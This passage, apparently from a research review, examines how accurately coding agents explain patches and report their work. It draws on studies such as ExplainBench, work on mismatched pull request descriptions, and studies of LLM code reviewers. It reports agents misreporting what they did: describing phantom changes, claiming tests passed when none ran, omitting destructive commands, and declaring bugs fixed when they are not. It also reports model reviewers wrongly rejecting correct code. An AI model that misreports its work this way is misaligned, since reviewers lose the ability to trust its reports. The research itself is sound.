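In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) translated 12 Defects4J bugs from Java to Python and had three models explain each failure from 93 combinations of evidence, such as the code, the failing test and the error message. Each explanation was scored on six yes-or-no criteria, some about substance, such as whether it identified the problem, and others about readability and length. The same model then used its explanation and the bug to write a fix. The table shows how many fixes passed the previously failing test when the explanations drew on three kinds of evidence at a time.

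| Model | No explanation | After the lowest-scoring quarter of explanations | After the highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |

Fixes that followed poor explanations worked less often than those that followed better ones, and for DeepSeek they worked less often than fixes generated without an explanation. Still, about a third of the fixes that followed the poorest explanations passed, and a reviewer who rejected every patch with a bad explanation would have discarded them.

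Bug difficulty may confound the comparison, since hard bugs probably get both worse explanations and worse fixes, whether or not one causes the other. The no-explanation figures come from only 36 attempts per model, and a patch that passes a single test may still be wrong. The results support looking more closely at a fix when the reason given for it is false, which is also the right response to cases in the top-right cell of the four-cell table.

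### Models asked to justify a verdict

Some repair systems use a model as a reviewer. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested what happens when such a model is also asked for reasons. They gave five models over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models could not run any code. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". A second also asked for a short explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was "no".

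GPT-4o rejected far more correct code when it had to give reasons. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, it rejected 26% of correct solutions when it only had to judge whether the code was correct, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and correct the code. It also accepted fewer buggy solutions, but it had accepted few to begin with. On MBPP, a larger set of basic tasks, the buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to nearly none, while the correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

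The other models did not all follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 26% with the shortest prompt to 36% with the longest on HumanEval. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its answers, it rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more than twice as many buggy ones. Asking for reasons made some models stricter but did not reliably make them more accurate.

Since the rejected code was correct, the stated reasons for rejecting it were false. Of the 4,190 reasons that Jin and Chen sorted, 48% were claims of a flaw in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task, 13% were claims of an error at a boundary, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and 12% were misreadings of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some tasks may be vague enough to make a few of the rejections fair, but that would not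 explain why rejections rose so much when only the prompt changed.

A machine reviewer's objection to a correct patch can be as specific and technical as a sound objection. If it claims a boundary error, a person reviewing the patch can easily check by running the program at the boundary. An objection that names no input on which the code fails is much harder to check.

### Whether the written reason drove the answer

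Jin and Chen's results also bear on faithfulness, meaning whether a model's stated reasons are its actual ones. One test is to change something in the prompt that should not matter and, if the answer changes, check whether the stated reasons mention it. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct solutions when asked only for a verdict and 120 when asked to explain and correct as well. The task and the code were identical, so the form of the request changed the verdict on at least 77 solutions. Yet the reasons Jin and Chen catalogued are about logic, boundaries and requirements, and no category covers the form of the request.

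The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, and GPT-4o writes its answer from beginning to end without a separate reasoning stage, so the written reasons came too late to influence the verdict. This counts against the possibility that the request merely led the model to look harder, and that the faults it then listed were its real grounds for rejection. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and the text of that reasoning can affect the result. This makes faithful reasons possible but does not guarantee them.

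With code, a model may also remember the fix. Defects4J dates from 2014, and its bugs and their fixes are public. Without any explanation, the three models that Porbeck and colleagues tested repaired 72% to 78% of the original Java bugs but only 31% to 50% of the same bugs translated into Python. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers judged the Java fixes by reading them and the Python fixes by running a test, and translation may have made some bugs harder. Still, recall of published fixes probably explains part of the difference. A rationale that derived a remembered fix step by step from the code could be entirely accurate and still omit that the model had remembered it. If the model did rely on recall, a reviewer of new code in a private project would have less reason to expect repairs of the same quality.

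In related work, Cai and colleagues split the long lists of tests for some bugs into several prompts, so that a model sometimes saw a test that exposes the bug and sometimes did not. Among the 404 bugs with both kinds of prompt, GPT-5 produced a passing patch for 113 with or without such a test, and for another 59 only with one. A rationale for one of the 113 might cite the failing test as the clue that led to the fix, even though the model could repair the bug without it.

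These findings come from short functions and old benchmark bugs, and none of the researchers set out to measure whether a repair agent's rationale is faithful. The agent writes the pull request message after the patch, so the message cannot have guided the code, although it may repeat a diagnosis that did. A reviewer can determine whether the message is accurate by reading and running the code, but testing whether it is faithful would require rerunning the agent with parts of the evidence removed, which is a job for the tool's developers.

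## Descriptions that do not match the code change

A reviewer can check some statements in a pull request message without running anything. Suppose the message for the download fix ended with "Add a test for neighbouring folders", but the diff changed only `read_upload`. The list of changed files would show that the test is missing. Why an agent writes such a sentence probably depends on what the model is summarizing.

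### Summarizing the diff or the session

A tool can write the change description from the finished diff. *Automated Description Generation for Software Patches* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchExplainer, which treats this as translation from code into English. The model receives the changed lines, the unchanged statements connected to them, the file and function names, and the same author's earlier descriptions, so that it can copy the project's style. PatchExplainer is an older system, but a current model can do the same job from a prompt that contains the diff.

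A model describing edits that already exist has little reason to list others, but it can still invent things. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a generated review comment that warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, although the diff touched no query. Earlier research cited in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found invented content in about 20% of generated commit messages.

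An agent that has just written a patch can describe it from its own session instead of from the diff. The session contains the task, the plan, the attempted edits and the output of every command, so it gives the model the purpose of the change and the test results, which a diff seldom shows. But it also contains steps the agent planned but never carried out, edits that failed, and edits it later undid or forgot to commit. A model that summarizes the session may report some of these steps and edits as done. That this causes mismatches in pull request descriptions is an inference, because the studies of mismatched descriptions compare the finished text with the diff and do not record how each agent wrote it.

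There is direct evidence of such mismatches in a related kind of text, the work report that an agent gives its user at the end of a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of real sessions. In one session, an agent reported that it had updated seven places in an interface with a tooltip, including a button on a chart. It had created the tooltip and imported it into the chart's file, but never attached it to the button. A report can also describe an earlier version of the code. In a test from *AgentSWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

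Some tools misreport their work more often than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted three faults: reporting that tests passed when none had run, leaving out a destructive command, and saying almost nothing after editing files. Google's Gemini CLI had one of these faults in five of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two. Most other configurations had none.

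### A score for mismatched descriptions

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents to find out how often the descriptions and diffs disagree. The requests come from AIDev, a public collection, and include 5,319 bug fixes as well as features, documentation and other work. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

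Gong and colleagues gave each request a similarity score between 0 and 1, made up of three parts:

- **Scope** (`s_s`): whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- **File type** (`s_f`): whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the changed files.
- **Task type** (`s_t`): whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix.

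```
s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t
```

File type has the largest weight because it is the easiest to verify. A request that scores below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

Suppose an agent submits the prefix patch for the download function, which lacks the separator and changes one file, with this message:

> Fix path traversal in downloads. Resolve the requested path in `read_upload`, require it to begin with the upload folder's path and a separator, and add tests for neighbouring folders.

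Two statements are false, since the diff contains neither the separator nor any tests. The paper gives no formulas for the three parts, so the values here are assumed. The length roughly suits the change (0.9), the only kind of file mentioned is missing from the diff (0), and the wording suits a bug fix (1.0). The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.57, so the request is flagged. Any request with a file-type value of 0 falls below the threshold, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6.

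Now suppose the message no longer mentions tests but still mentions the separator. It then refers to no kind of file that the diff lacks, so the file-type value might be 1. The score would then rise to 0.97 and the request would pass, although the message is wrong about the one detail that the security of the fix depends on. The score accounts for missing kinds of files, but not for whether each sentence in the message matches the code.

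### How many descriptions were wrong

The score flagged 406 requests, or 1.7%. To test it, two researchers read 600 requests and labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the code. Only misaligned descriptions counted as mismatches. About a quarter of the score's flags were false alarms (precision 0.742), and it missed nearly half of the misaligned requests (recall 0.548). These rates fit a sample with 42 misaligned requests, of which the score found 23 while wrongly flagging eight others. That is a small number of misaligned requests for judging a detector, and Gong and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same 600 requests.

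The true rate could therefore be well above 1.7%. In the sample, 19 of the 569 unflagged requests were misaligned. The same share of all 22,841 unflagged requests in the collection would add about 760 mismatches and bring the overall rate to between 4% and 5%. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers picked the sample partly by score, and it contains about three times as many flagged requests as a random sample would. Counting partial mismatches would raise all of these figures.

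The rate also differed greatly between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
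| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partially aligned or misaligned with the code. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes missing from the diff, which the researchers call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. Five rarer types make up the rest. Phantom changes accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's cases and 53.5% of the cases among bug fixes, whereas Cursor's descriptions mostly omitted changes. These shares partly reflect the detector, since the researchers added 374 pull requests to their reading list because its score had flagged them.

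For a reviewer of a security fix, a change that the message omits may be worse than one it describes but the code doesn't contain. A reviewer who looks for a test the message mentions will easily notice that it is missing, but nothing prompts them to examine an unmentioned change in the diff.

### Why maintainers rejected the flagged requests

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The difference is 51.7 percentage points, though Gong and colleagues describe it as 51.7% lower acceptance. In relative terms, a flagged request was about 65% less likely to be merged. The gap was slightly larger for bug fixes. The score flagged 113 of the 5,319 bug-fix requests, and maintainers merged 17.7% of those, compared with 73.6% of the rest.

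Much of the gap in merge rates comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged requests and had only eight of them merged. The gap therefore may not mean that reviewers noticed the false descriptions and turned the patches down. Without Copilot, maintainers merged 107 of 172 flagged requests (62%) and about 82% of the others, which shrinks the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. Most of the remaining gap comes from Codex.

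Many of Copilot's flagged requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". They also advise people who use agents to verify that the agent committed its changes. This advice suggests that some agents opened a pull request describing the intended work and then failed or stopped. Agents had also failed or reached a usage limit in some of the rejected bug fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read. A maintainer who closes an empty request has no patch to judge, so the accuracy of the description hardly matters.

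In a regression by Gong and colleagues, the link between mismatch and merging remained after controlling for the amount of code changed, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. These controls should account for part of the effect of empty diffs. They do not capture whether an agent had given up halfway, or whether the description and the code were both poor because the task was hard. The data are observational, and nobody gave reviewers the same patch with different descriptions.

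The comparison group is no better a record of careful review. Codex wrote 72% of the requests in the collection. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger part of AIDev, found that the median Codex request was merged or closed after 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. Whoever merged such a request may have read the code in Codex beforehand, or not at all. Only 22% of all requests received a comment from a person. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected agent requests were closed without a comment on any line of the code.

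The delay that Gong and colleagues report is even weaker evidence. Flagged requests that were eventually merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others, and they count the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request. This is waiting time, and reviewers probably spent very little of it reading. Three very slow requests also raise the flagged average. The breakdown by agent leaves them out, and the other 112 merged requests average about 34 hours. Copilot's flagged requests were merged faster than its others.

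The study supports the modest conclusion that maintainers rarely merge pull requests whose descriptions grossly mismatch the code when the work looks unfinished. Outside Copilot, maintainers merged most such pull requests despite the mismatch. The study provides little evidence about how reviewers respond to a complete patch with a false sentence in its description.

### Two studies with better results

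Two other studies of the same collection also compared descriptions with code. In one of them, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) analysed 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, and concluded that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a model called CodeBERT, the similarity between description and diff averaged 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the maximum. With a related model, GraphCodeBERT, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78.

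Part of the explanation is the choice of pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge kept only merged pull requests with a usable diff, which would have excluded the unfinished ones that probably produced many of Gong and colleagues' phantom changes.

The measure is also lenient. An embedding captures what a text is about, and even a false description of a patch is usually about the same function and bug, so the message that mentions a separator and the one that doesn't would get nearly identical scores. The study also has no baseline of descriptions paired with the wrong diffs. If such pairs scored 0.90, an average of 0.94 would mean very little. The scale does seem narrow, because even the least similar of the 24,014 agent requests scored 0.72 with CodeBERT. A simpler measure based on shared words gave averages near zero for both agents and people, but this is also hard to interpret, since an accurate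 summary need not repeat the names in the code.

Gong and colleagues tested a different embedding model as a detector of mismatched descriptions. It flagged 60% of all requests, but only 8% of its flags in the test sample were correct. Embeddings are therefore poor evidence of whether a description is accurate.

Pham and Ghaleb found mixed results. For individual commits, they had a model write a message from the diff and measured how similar the real message was to it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents' messages and 0.68 for people's. They also had GPT-4o rate the real messages out of 10, and the median was 4 for agents and 2 for people. Both methods use a model's output as the standard, and Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that a model may favour text that resembles its own.

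For whole pull requests, people scored slightly higher than agents, 0.88 against 0.86. But this score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the diff. If an agent listed the same nonexistent test in its commit message and its description, the two would match. Pham and Ghaleb also found that long commit messages were the best predictor of a high score for an agent's description, which may reflect the measure more than the description's accuracy.

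### Finding a false sentence

None of these measures assesses statements one at a time. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tested whether language models could do so for commit messages. Six openly available models had to identify messages that disagreed with their diffs. On average, they caught 86% of the inconsistent messages but correctly accepted only 64% of the consistent ones. Because most messages match in everyday use, reviewers would get so many false alarms that they would soon ignore the warnings. If 2% of Gong and colleagues' requests were misaligned and performance stayed the same, the models would find about 400 of the 465 mismatches and raise more than 8,000 false alarms.

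A newer model with more information did much better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each statement in 409 work reports with the session log. When asked only to find false or unsupported claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of its objections were right. With detailed instructions on what to check, based on common errors from other sessions, it found 87%, and 91% of its objections were right. The researchers scored it against their own labels, and they note that the labels and the detector could share errors.

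Checking each statement separately also reveals far more errors than scoring the whole text. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The 37% figure is not comparable with 1.7%, because many of the claims concern test results or whether the software works, which readers cannot confirm from a diff. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken, while 235 overstated what the work achieved, often alongside a true account of the edits.

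Some errors lie between these two kinds. One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user clicked a "Load more" button. GPT-6 Astra missed the difference when given only the simple request and caught it with the detailed instructions. A reviewer who checked that the diff contained a list and a way to load more entries would have found both, despite the mismatch.

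## Explanations that misstate what the patch does when run

A reviewer who finds every described change in the diff still doesn't know how the program behaves once it runs. *ExplainBench* gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Pylint can warn about duplicated code, and its setting `min-similarity-lines` controls how many lines have to match. According to the bug report, a value of 0 should switch the check off. An agent called Lingxi added two lines to the class that looks for duplicates:

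```diff
+if self.min_lines <= 0:
+    return
```

Lingxi then reported that a value of 0 now disabled the check and that the fix "resolves the issue completely". The tests that reproduce the bug never run the method Lingxi changed, so they fail exactly as before, although the report matches the diff and the diff looks reasonable.

The same could happen in the download application. Suppose it had a second function besides `read_upload` for reading uploaded files, and the server used that one for visitors' requests. An agent could add a correct check to `read_upload` and describe it accurately, and visitors could still download `config.ini`. A reviewer would have to check which function the server calls, or send a request and see what comes back, to notice the problem.

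Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which a user reported missing database tables and the agent added calls to a routine meant to create them. The agent told the user that the tables would now exist before anything queried them, but after restarting the server, the user got the same errors. The routine split its database commands into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did. When users challenged false or unsupported claims in agents' reports, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

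### Intent and effect as exam questions

ExplainBench measures how often this happens by separating a patch's intent, which is what it should make the program do, from its effect, which is what it does when run. In the pylint case, the intent was to silence a warning, but the patch had no effect on the tests.

ExplainBench gives a language model the agent's explanation, but not the patch, and asks it multiple-choice questions about the bug and the patch. If the explanation is informative and true, this reader model should answer correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) had already judged explanations by their use to a second model, which learned from them during training and was then tested without them. The reader in ExplainBench gets no training and sees the explanation while answering. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini as the reader because a stronger model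 might work out the answers from its own knowledge.

Each bug comes with four questions:

| | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Which expression completes a test that exposes the bug? | What happens when this test runs before and after the agent's patch? |
| One function | Which expression best describes the change that the developers intended at a given line? | Which expression has a different value before and after the agent's patch? |

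Every question includes the option "Explanation insufficient to answer".

Running the code determines the correct answers. For the whole-program questions, the researchers use property-based tests, which try many inputs to check a rule that should hold for all of them. For the page-count function, the rule could be that the pages have room for every item and that one page fewer would not. The incorrect patch `n // size + 1` breaks this rule at 20 items but passes a test with 25. An agent running on GPT-5.2 wrote such tests for 98% of the bugs, guided by the developers' patch and test, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Every test had to fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' fix.

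To make an intent question, the researchers hide the rule and offer several expressions to put in its place. They run the test with each wrong option to confirm that it is wrong, meaning that the test passes on the buggy program or fails on the fixed one. For an effect question, they run the complete test before and after the agent's patch and record whether it passes or, if it fails, the failing line and the error.

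The questions about one function need a closer look at the run. A tracer records each statement as it executes, along with the values of the variables. Let `s(i)` be the statement executed at step `i` and `v(i)` the values after it. The question concerns the first step at which the buggy program B and the patched program P differ:

```
first difference = smallest i where v_B(i) ≠ v_P(i) or s_B(i) ≠ s_P(i)
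```

A model then proposes ten expressions that should differ at this point and ten that should not, and a debugger evaluates all of them in both programs. For the page-count function with 25 items, the return value changes from 2 to 3, while `n % size` is 5 in both. The researchers pick a correct option spelled similarly to the wrong ones so that it doesn't stand out. They use the developers' patch as P for questions about intent and the agent's patch for questions about effect. If the agent's patch makes no difference anywhere, the correct answer is "The patch has no effect".

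### One question worked through

One set of questions concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Its tables used to wrap arrays with named fields in a special class, `NdarrayMixin`, and the developers wanted them to become ordinary columns. In shortened form, the reader model sees this test:

```python
@given(...)
def test(array):
    table = Table([array], names=["col1"])
    col = table["col1"]
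    assert ______
```

The correct option for the blank is `isinstance(col, Column)`. With `isinstance(col, NdarrayMixin)` or `not isinstance(col, Column)`, the test would pass on the buggy program. The other two options are `hasattr(col, 'mask')` and "Explanation insufficient to answer".

If the agent had written, "Arrays with named fields now become ordinary columns instead of going into a wrapper class", the reader model could choose correctly. With only "Removed the special case for arrays with named fields", the explanation could be true and match the diff, but a reader would not learn what such an array turns into, so the reader model should answer that the explanation is insufficient.

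In the effect question, the reader model is given the completed test and predicts its result before and after the patch. If the patch works, the assertion fails before it and the test passes after it. If the patch does nothing, the assertion fails both times. The explanation is the model's only evidence about the patch, so if the agent wrote that the bug was gone, the model will probably answer that the test passes after the patch.

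The explanation score is the share of questions that the reader model answers correctly:

```
S = (1/|D|) × Σ_d [ (1/|B|) × Σ_b a(b,d) ]
```

Here D is the set of four question types and B is the set of bugs. The value `a(b,d)` is 1 if the model answers question `d` about bug `b` correctly and 0 otherwise. The model answers each question five times, and the researchers average the results. A blank explanation scores 0 because the model always chooses "insufficient" when given one.

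### Five agents in two rankings

The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, each with a written issue and tests. The researchers kept 297. Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives some of the reasons for dropping the others. In 13 cases the developers' patch failed the tests, and in 67 recording a run changed the program's state. One recording reached 70 gigabytes. The researchers found no significant difference between the remaining bugs and the full set in projects, difficulty or patch size.

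They scored five agents from the top 20 on the benchmark's public leaderboard in February 2026, using the explanations that the agents had written when they submitted their patches. Sina gives these figures for three of them:

| Agent | Bugs repaired | Rank for repair | Explanation score | Rank for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% | 1 | 0.558 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 73% | 4 | 0.597 | 1 |
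| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 5 | 0.435 | 5 |

The other two agents, refact and Lingxi, came second and third for explanation, so their scores lie between 0.558 and 0.597.

The evidence shows that a high repair rate does not guarantee good explanations. In fact, trae-agent had an advantage, because merely asserting that the patch works leads to the right answer on the whole-program effect question whenever the patch does work. The researchers go further and conclude that the quality of an agent's explanations is independent of its skill at repair. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from five agents, and the worst at repair was also the worst at explaining. The other four score within 0.039 of each other, about 46 of 1,188 questions, and a different selection of bugs could change the order. The reported standard error, below 0.01, reflects only how much the score varies when the model answers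 the same questions again.

The differences probably come largely from the instructions each tool gives its model. OpenHands submits its work through a `finish` tool that expects a message with "a clear summary of actions taken and their results". The corresponding tool in trae-agent has no message field, and trae-agent's explanations are often short or absent. The refact prompt calls for a summary with the suspected root cause, while the mini-SWE-agent prompt doesn't mention explanations. The score therefore partly measures whether a developer included such an instruction, which would take a minute to add.

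All five agents scored better on the whole program than on single functions. For OpenHands, Sina reports 0.723 on whole-program intent and 0.353 on single-function intent. These and the overall score imply an average of about 0.66 on the two effect questions.

### Vague explanations and false ones

If the reader model wrongly chooses "insufficient", the researchers count the explanation as uninformative. If it chooses any other wrong option, they count the explanation as misaligned, meaning that it misled the model. A single explanation can fail in both ways.

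This happened with a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's `loaddata` command fills a database from files called fixtures. It searches a fixtures folder in each application automatically, and developers can list further folders in a setting called `FIXTURE_DIRS`. If they list an application's own folder there, Django should raise an error. It failed to do so when the setting held the folder as a `Path` object, because Python does not treat a `Path` as equal to a string with the same text:

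```python
"/srv/app/fixtures" == Path("/srv/app/fixtures")   # False
```

The developers fixed this in one line, by converting every entry in the setting to a string before looking for the application's folder among them. The agent left that line unchanged and rewrote a neighbouring check for folders that appear twice in the setting, so the reported bug remained. In its explanation, the agent wrote that 59 of 59 tests had passed, that Django now detected duplicates in mixed `Path` and string form, and that the issue was "completely resolved". The claim about duplicates may well be true, since the new code converts all the folders to one form before comparing them.

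The reader model found the explanation insufficient on whole-program intent because it mentioned only that duplicate detection now worked properly, not the missing error. On the effect questions, the model wrongly answered that the test would pass after the patch and that the function's return value had changed.

Across the five agents, explanations of whole-program intent were seldom misleading but often uninformative. For trae-agent, according to Sina, 32% of questions about whole-program intent were answered "insufficient" and only about 5% got another wrong answer. Explanations of a single function's intent were misleading much more often. For every agent, explanations of whole-program effect failed mainly by being misleading. The reader model still predicted that the reproducing test would pass for 79.30% of wrong patches.

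An agent's report of success is then only weak evidence that its patch is correct. Of trae-agent's patches, 18% are wrong. If the reader model expects a pass for 79.3% of the wrong patches and, in the best case, for every correct one, then 0.18 × 0.793 / (0.18 × 0.793 + 0.82), or about 15%, of the patches it expects to pass are wrong. Learning that the agent considers the bug fixed therefore lowers the chance of a wrong patch by only about three percentage points. For mini-SWE-agent, the chance falls from 41% to 36%. Both results use the 79.3% average over all five agents, and the true rates may differ between them.

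The prompt may have made the reader model more likely to predict a pass. It begins, "An AI agent fixed a bug in a code repository", which implies that the patch works. This wording can't explain the whole result, since the model chose "insufficient" when the explanation was blank. But it could have swayed the model when an explanation was vague about the outcome.

### Passing checks that say nothing about the bug

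Agents may overstate their success because they run checks that can't show whether the bug is fixed. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) examined the checks that agents ran and passed while working on a repair, and found that 46.0% carried no information about the reported bug because they also pass on the buggy code. The agents' tools don't flag such checks. Most runs (72.9%) also contained at least one check that did distinguish the buggy code from the patch. The problem was at least as pronounced with a second recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

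The 59 tests in the Django explanation fit this pattern. The agent had added two, and the other 57 had never caught the bug, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had fixed it. A test the agent writes can also be too closely tied to its patch. Of the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix.

Newer agents still overstate their work in other tasks. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, had 12 agents review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Runs with overstated reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. Checking whether an agent opened a file is much easier than checking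 whether its patch works, so these omissions are hard to excuse as honest mistakes.

### A model in place of the reviewer

The 79.30% does not measure how often wrong patches would fool human reviewers, who usually have the diff next to the explanation and may know the project or distrust the agent. The diff would not have helped them much in the pylint case, but in the Django case a reviewer who compared it with the issue might have seen that the agent had changed the wrong check.

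The researchers did compare the reader model with people on a small scale. Two of them answered 40 randomly chosen questions from the explanations alone, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa between their answers and the model's was 0.7. This statistic corrects the observed agreement `p_o` for the agreement `p_e` that chance would produce:

```
κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

If chance agreement was about 25%, a kappa of 0.7 means the model and the people gave the same answer on roughly 31 of the 40 questions. That is reasonable support for using the model as a reader, but there were only about ten questions for each of the four types. The people answered under the same conditions as the model, without the patch, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have judged a pull request.

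Some questions are also hard for reasons that would not matter to a reviewer. In one, the explanation described how a numerical array caused warnings in the plotting library Matplotlib. One researcher inferred that, without the patch, the test would stop with a type error. Another inferred that it would reach its final check and fail there because of the warnings, and a third agreed with the second. A reviewer would have understood from the explanation that the code produced warnings and that the agent considered them fixed.

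### The developers' patch as the standard

The researchers can observe a patch's effect by running it, but to establish intent they have to assume that the developers' own patch reflects what everyone wanted. This assumption matters most for the questions about one function. Suppose the developers of the download application had put the path check in the function that receives the visitor's request, while an agent put an equally good check in `read_upload`. An accurate explanation of the agent's patch would be little help with a question about the request function, and if the reader model guessed wrong, the explanation would count as misleading. Cases like this could account for part of OpenHands' low score of 0.353. Yoshida and colleagues' grading could similarly penalise a true description of a different fix.

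Sometimes the developers' intent cannot be inferred from the issue. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) notes that some issues in SWE-bench Verified do not fully describe the expected behaviour. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to deprecate a feature called `length_is`. The benchmark's test requires a warning with the developers' exact wording, which the issue does not include. An agent could issue the right type of warning in its own words, report this correctly, and still fail the test.

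Other tests in the benchmark are too weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a model to invent wrong patches that the tests would accept, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests covered 251 of the 500 bugs and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. The repair rates of the five leading agents fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. Some of the new tests may be too strict.

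These flaws affect ExplainBench less than the repair leaderboard, since ExplainBench has its own property-based tests for the whole-program questions. But those tests still use the developers' patch as the standard of correctness, and the agent that wrote them had the developers' tests as a guide. An overly strict test causes a justified report of success to be counted as misleading, which exaggerates the agents' overconfidence, while an overly weak test lets a false report pass as true. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so the 79.30% could be too high or too low.

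### Auditing an explanation by running the code

The researchers built the ExplanationAuditAgent to improve explanations after they are written. It receives the issue, the patch and the original explanation, and writes its own tests to check the explanation's claims. One of its tools runs each test before and after the patch and returns both results. Another traces the chain of calls that leads to a function, which could show that a test never reaches the changed method in pylint. MetaReJ, by contrast, looks for contradictions in a model's answers without running the patch.

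The audit agent leaves the patch unchanged. If its test results contradict the explanation, it revises the explanation and cites the evidence. If they agree, it adds a note on what it tested and why the results support the explanation.

For the Django bug, the audit agent found that a `Path` in `FIXTURE_DIRS` equal to the application's own folder still raised no error. It added this to the explanation, labeled "important caveat", with steps to reproduce the failure. The reader model then answered both whole-program questions correctly. The caveat helped with intent as well as effect, because it described the error that should have been raised.

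Auditing raised the explanation scores of all five agents, by 10.9% on average. It cost about $0.05 per explanation, around a ninth of the $0.45 that Iranmanesh and colleagues paid for one attempt at repairing a vulnerability. That average gain would take OpenHands from 0.597 to about 0.66, so the reader model would still get about a third of the questions wrong. The audit most helped mini-SWE-agent and trae-agent, whose tools did least to prompt for an explanation. In 60 of their audited explanations, the most common additions described how the code behaved before and after the patch (46%) and which parts had not changed (26%).

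The researchers take these additions as a sign that audited explanations would also be more useful to developers. They may be right, but the score was bound to improve because the audit agent runs a test before and after the patch, which is what the effect question is about. GPT-5-mini is also both the auditor and the reader, and it may find its own phrasing easier to follow than a person would.

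The notes of confirmation can also mislead, because an audit agent can write a test that passes on the buggy code just as easily as a repair agent can. A reviewer would then read two reports of success instead of one. A caveat like the one for Django is easier to trust because a reviewer can repeat the steps and see that the error does not appear. A confirmation is about as reliable as the tests behind it, and a reviewer can judge those only if the note includes them.

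## How accurate machine-written vulnerability descriptions are

A false statement about a vulnerability can do damage earlier than a false statement about its patch, because repair agents often start from a description of the flaw, which a model may also have written. The reviewer then receives a patch and a rationale that agree with the description, and all three may contain the same mistake.

A vulnerability description makes several claims at once, and one can be wrong while the rest are right. For the download function, the claims are:

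| Claim | In the download example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | Path traversal (CWE-22) | Compare the behaviour with the catalogue's definition |
| Location | The line in `read_upload` that joins the paths | Read the function and the code that calls it |
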